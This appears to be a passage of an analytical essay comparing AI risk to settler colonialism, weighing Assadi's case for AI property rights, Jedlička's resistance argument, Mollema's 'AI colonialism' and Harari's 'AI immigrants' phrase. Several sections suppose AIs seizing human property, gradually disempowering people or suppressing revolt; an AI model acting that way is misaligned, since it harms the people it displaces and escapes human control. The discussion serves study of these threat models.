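Assadi's theory fits the Cherokee less well. He says Thomas Jefferson's policy was rational, though not necessarily just. The government encouraged Indians to take up intensive farming and then acquired the land they no longer needed, partly through pressure. In Assadi's view, Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks this damaged American interests, because other tribes learned not to trust treaties.

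The Cherokee had done much of what Assadi recommends but still lost their land. Their expulsion didn't make white Georgians fear for their own farms, because everyone could see that the state was targeting Indians. Fear of being next protects a group only if powerful people think the same thing could happen to them. Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain an AI that saw people as Jackson saw Indians.

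Filan also concluded from the case that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them. He imagined AIs that each had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. If 100 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 per cent, and others might then follow. Assadi found this concerning but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

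Allotment is a harder test, because the owners held their plots under American law. Tribes still lost most of their land, while settlers around them kept secure titles and went on investing. Evidently, a legal system can take a great deal from one group without making everyone else fear for their own property.

Assadi could fairly reply that allotment was neither total nor a massacre, and that the tribes did not start out in the same property system as the settlers. He also told AXRP that people might one day "end up like the Cherokees or something", with less than they were supposed to get. He puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at around 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

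These figures leave out slow, lawful loss. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. Secure property rights would protect what the AIs had bought as well as what people had left, so his proposal might prevent a violent takeover but make a gradual one harder to reverse.

### Would people let it happen?

Residents have rarely stood by while others took their land or work. Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that writers on gradual disempowerment forget this. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose scenario is similar, for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. In his view, both scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but neglect feedback that could slow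 it.

He gives several examples of resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. He expects politics to divide between people whose living depends on AI and people who lose work or freedom because of it. He also expects the outcome to vary among the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

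Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI. This break could come before the technology and change or stop its development. A prediction of disempowerment might then prove false because people believed it and acted on it.

The settler cases support only part of this argument, because resistance helped end settlement in some places and led governments to increase it in others. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they think automated security forces could suppress it. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but he doesn't estimate how likely the others are.

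### Who is the colonizer?

Some scholars think the comparison treats the wrong party as the colonizer. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) uses "AI colonialism" to describe how companies and powerful states build AI from other people's data, minerals, energy and labour, much of it from poorer countries. In this view, the people who control AI systems are the colonizers, and the systems are their tools.

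This kind of colonialism resembles British India more than Australia, because the companies need the people whose data and work they use. Mollema's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much wealth moves from one country to another. Its definition of colonialism is also so broad that it could cover much of international business. But it keeps attention on the people who profit, and talk of "AI settlers" can hide them.

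Mollema's account could describe an earlier stage and the settler comparison a later one. AI companies need people's writing and labour today, but may need less of both as their agents improve. They would then shift from exploiting people to replacing them, the reverse of what happened in French Algeria.

A different objection applies to both accounts. Tuck and Yang (2012) insist in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* that decolonization means giving back Indigenous land and life. They object when teachers and academics use the word for other improvements, such as changing a curriculum, because this lets settlers feel innocent while keeping the land. They don't discuss AI, but Mollema's plan to "decolonize" it wouldn't return any land either.

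Their objection also applies to an Australian or American who fears becoming a "native" in a world of AI settlers. Such a person may live on land that its earlier owners are still trying to get back. Using the history to learn how a law on land sales works is easier to defend than using it to claim the same moral standing as the people who lost their land.

### Does "AI immigrants" lend credit to hostility towards migrants?

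Tuck and Yang write that "Settlers are not immigrants", because only settlers replace the laws of the place they move to. By this distinction, Harari's phrase "AI immigrants" fits today's agents, which have to operate under existing law. But his warning that AI might take power describes something closer to settlement.

The phrase can harm human migrants. Harari was careful to say that he was less sure of his complaints when they concerned people, but a listener may remember only the claim that immigrants are a threat. Someone who already believes in the Great Replacement could easily use the comparison as support.

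The main reasons to worry about agents don't apply to human migrants. A migrant can't make a thousand copies of herself overnight, and no company owns her or can rewrite her goals. Her interests certainly count morally. Even if every fear about AI agents proved correct, that would not be evidence against human migrants.

Assadi uses the same comparison to make a hopeful point. He told AXRP that a highly skilled worker who moves from India to the United States benefits Americans who never receive his wages, and that AIs could do the same. The comparison can make AI sound either threatening or welcome, depending on what the speaker already thinks of immigration.

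Researchers could test whether Harari's wording changes people's views of human migrants. They could give one group his warning about "AI immigrants" and another group the same warning about "AI software", then ask both groups about immigration.
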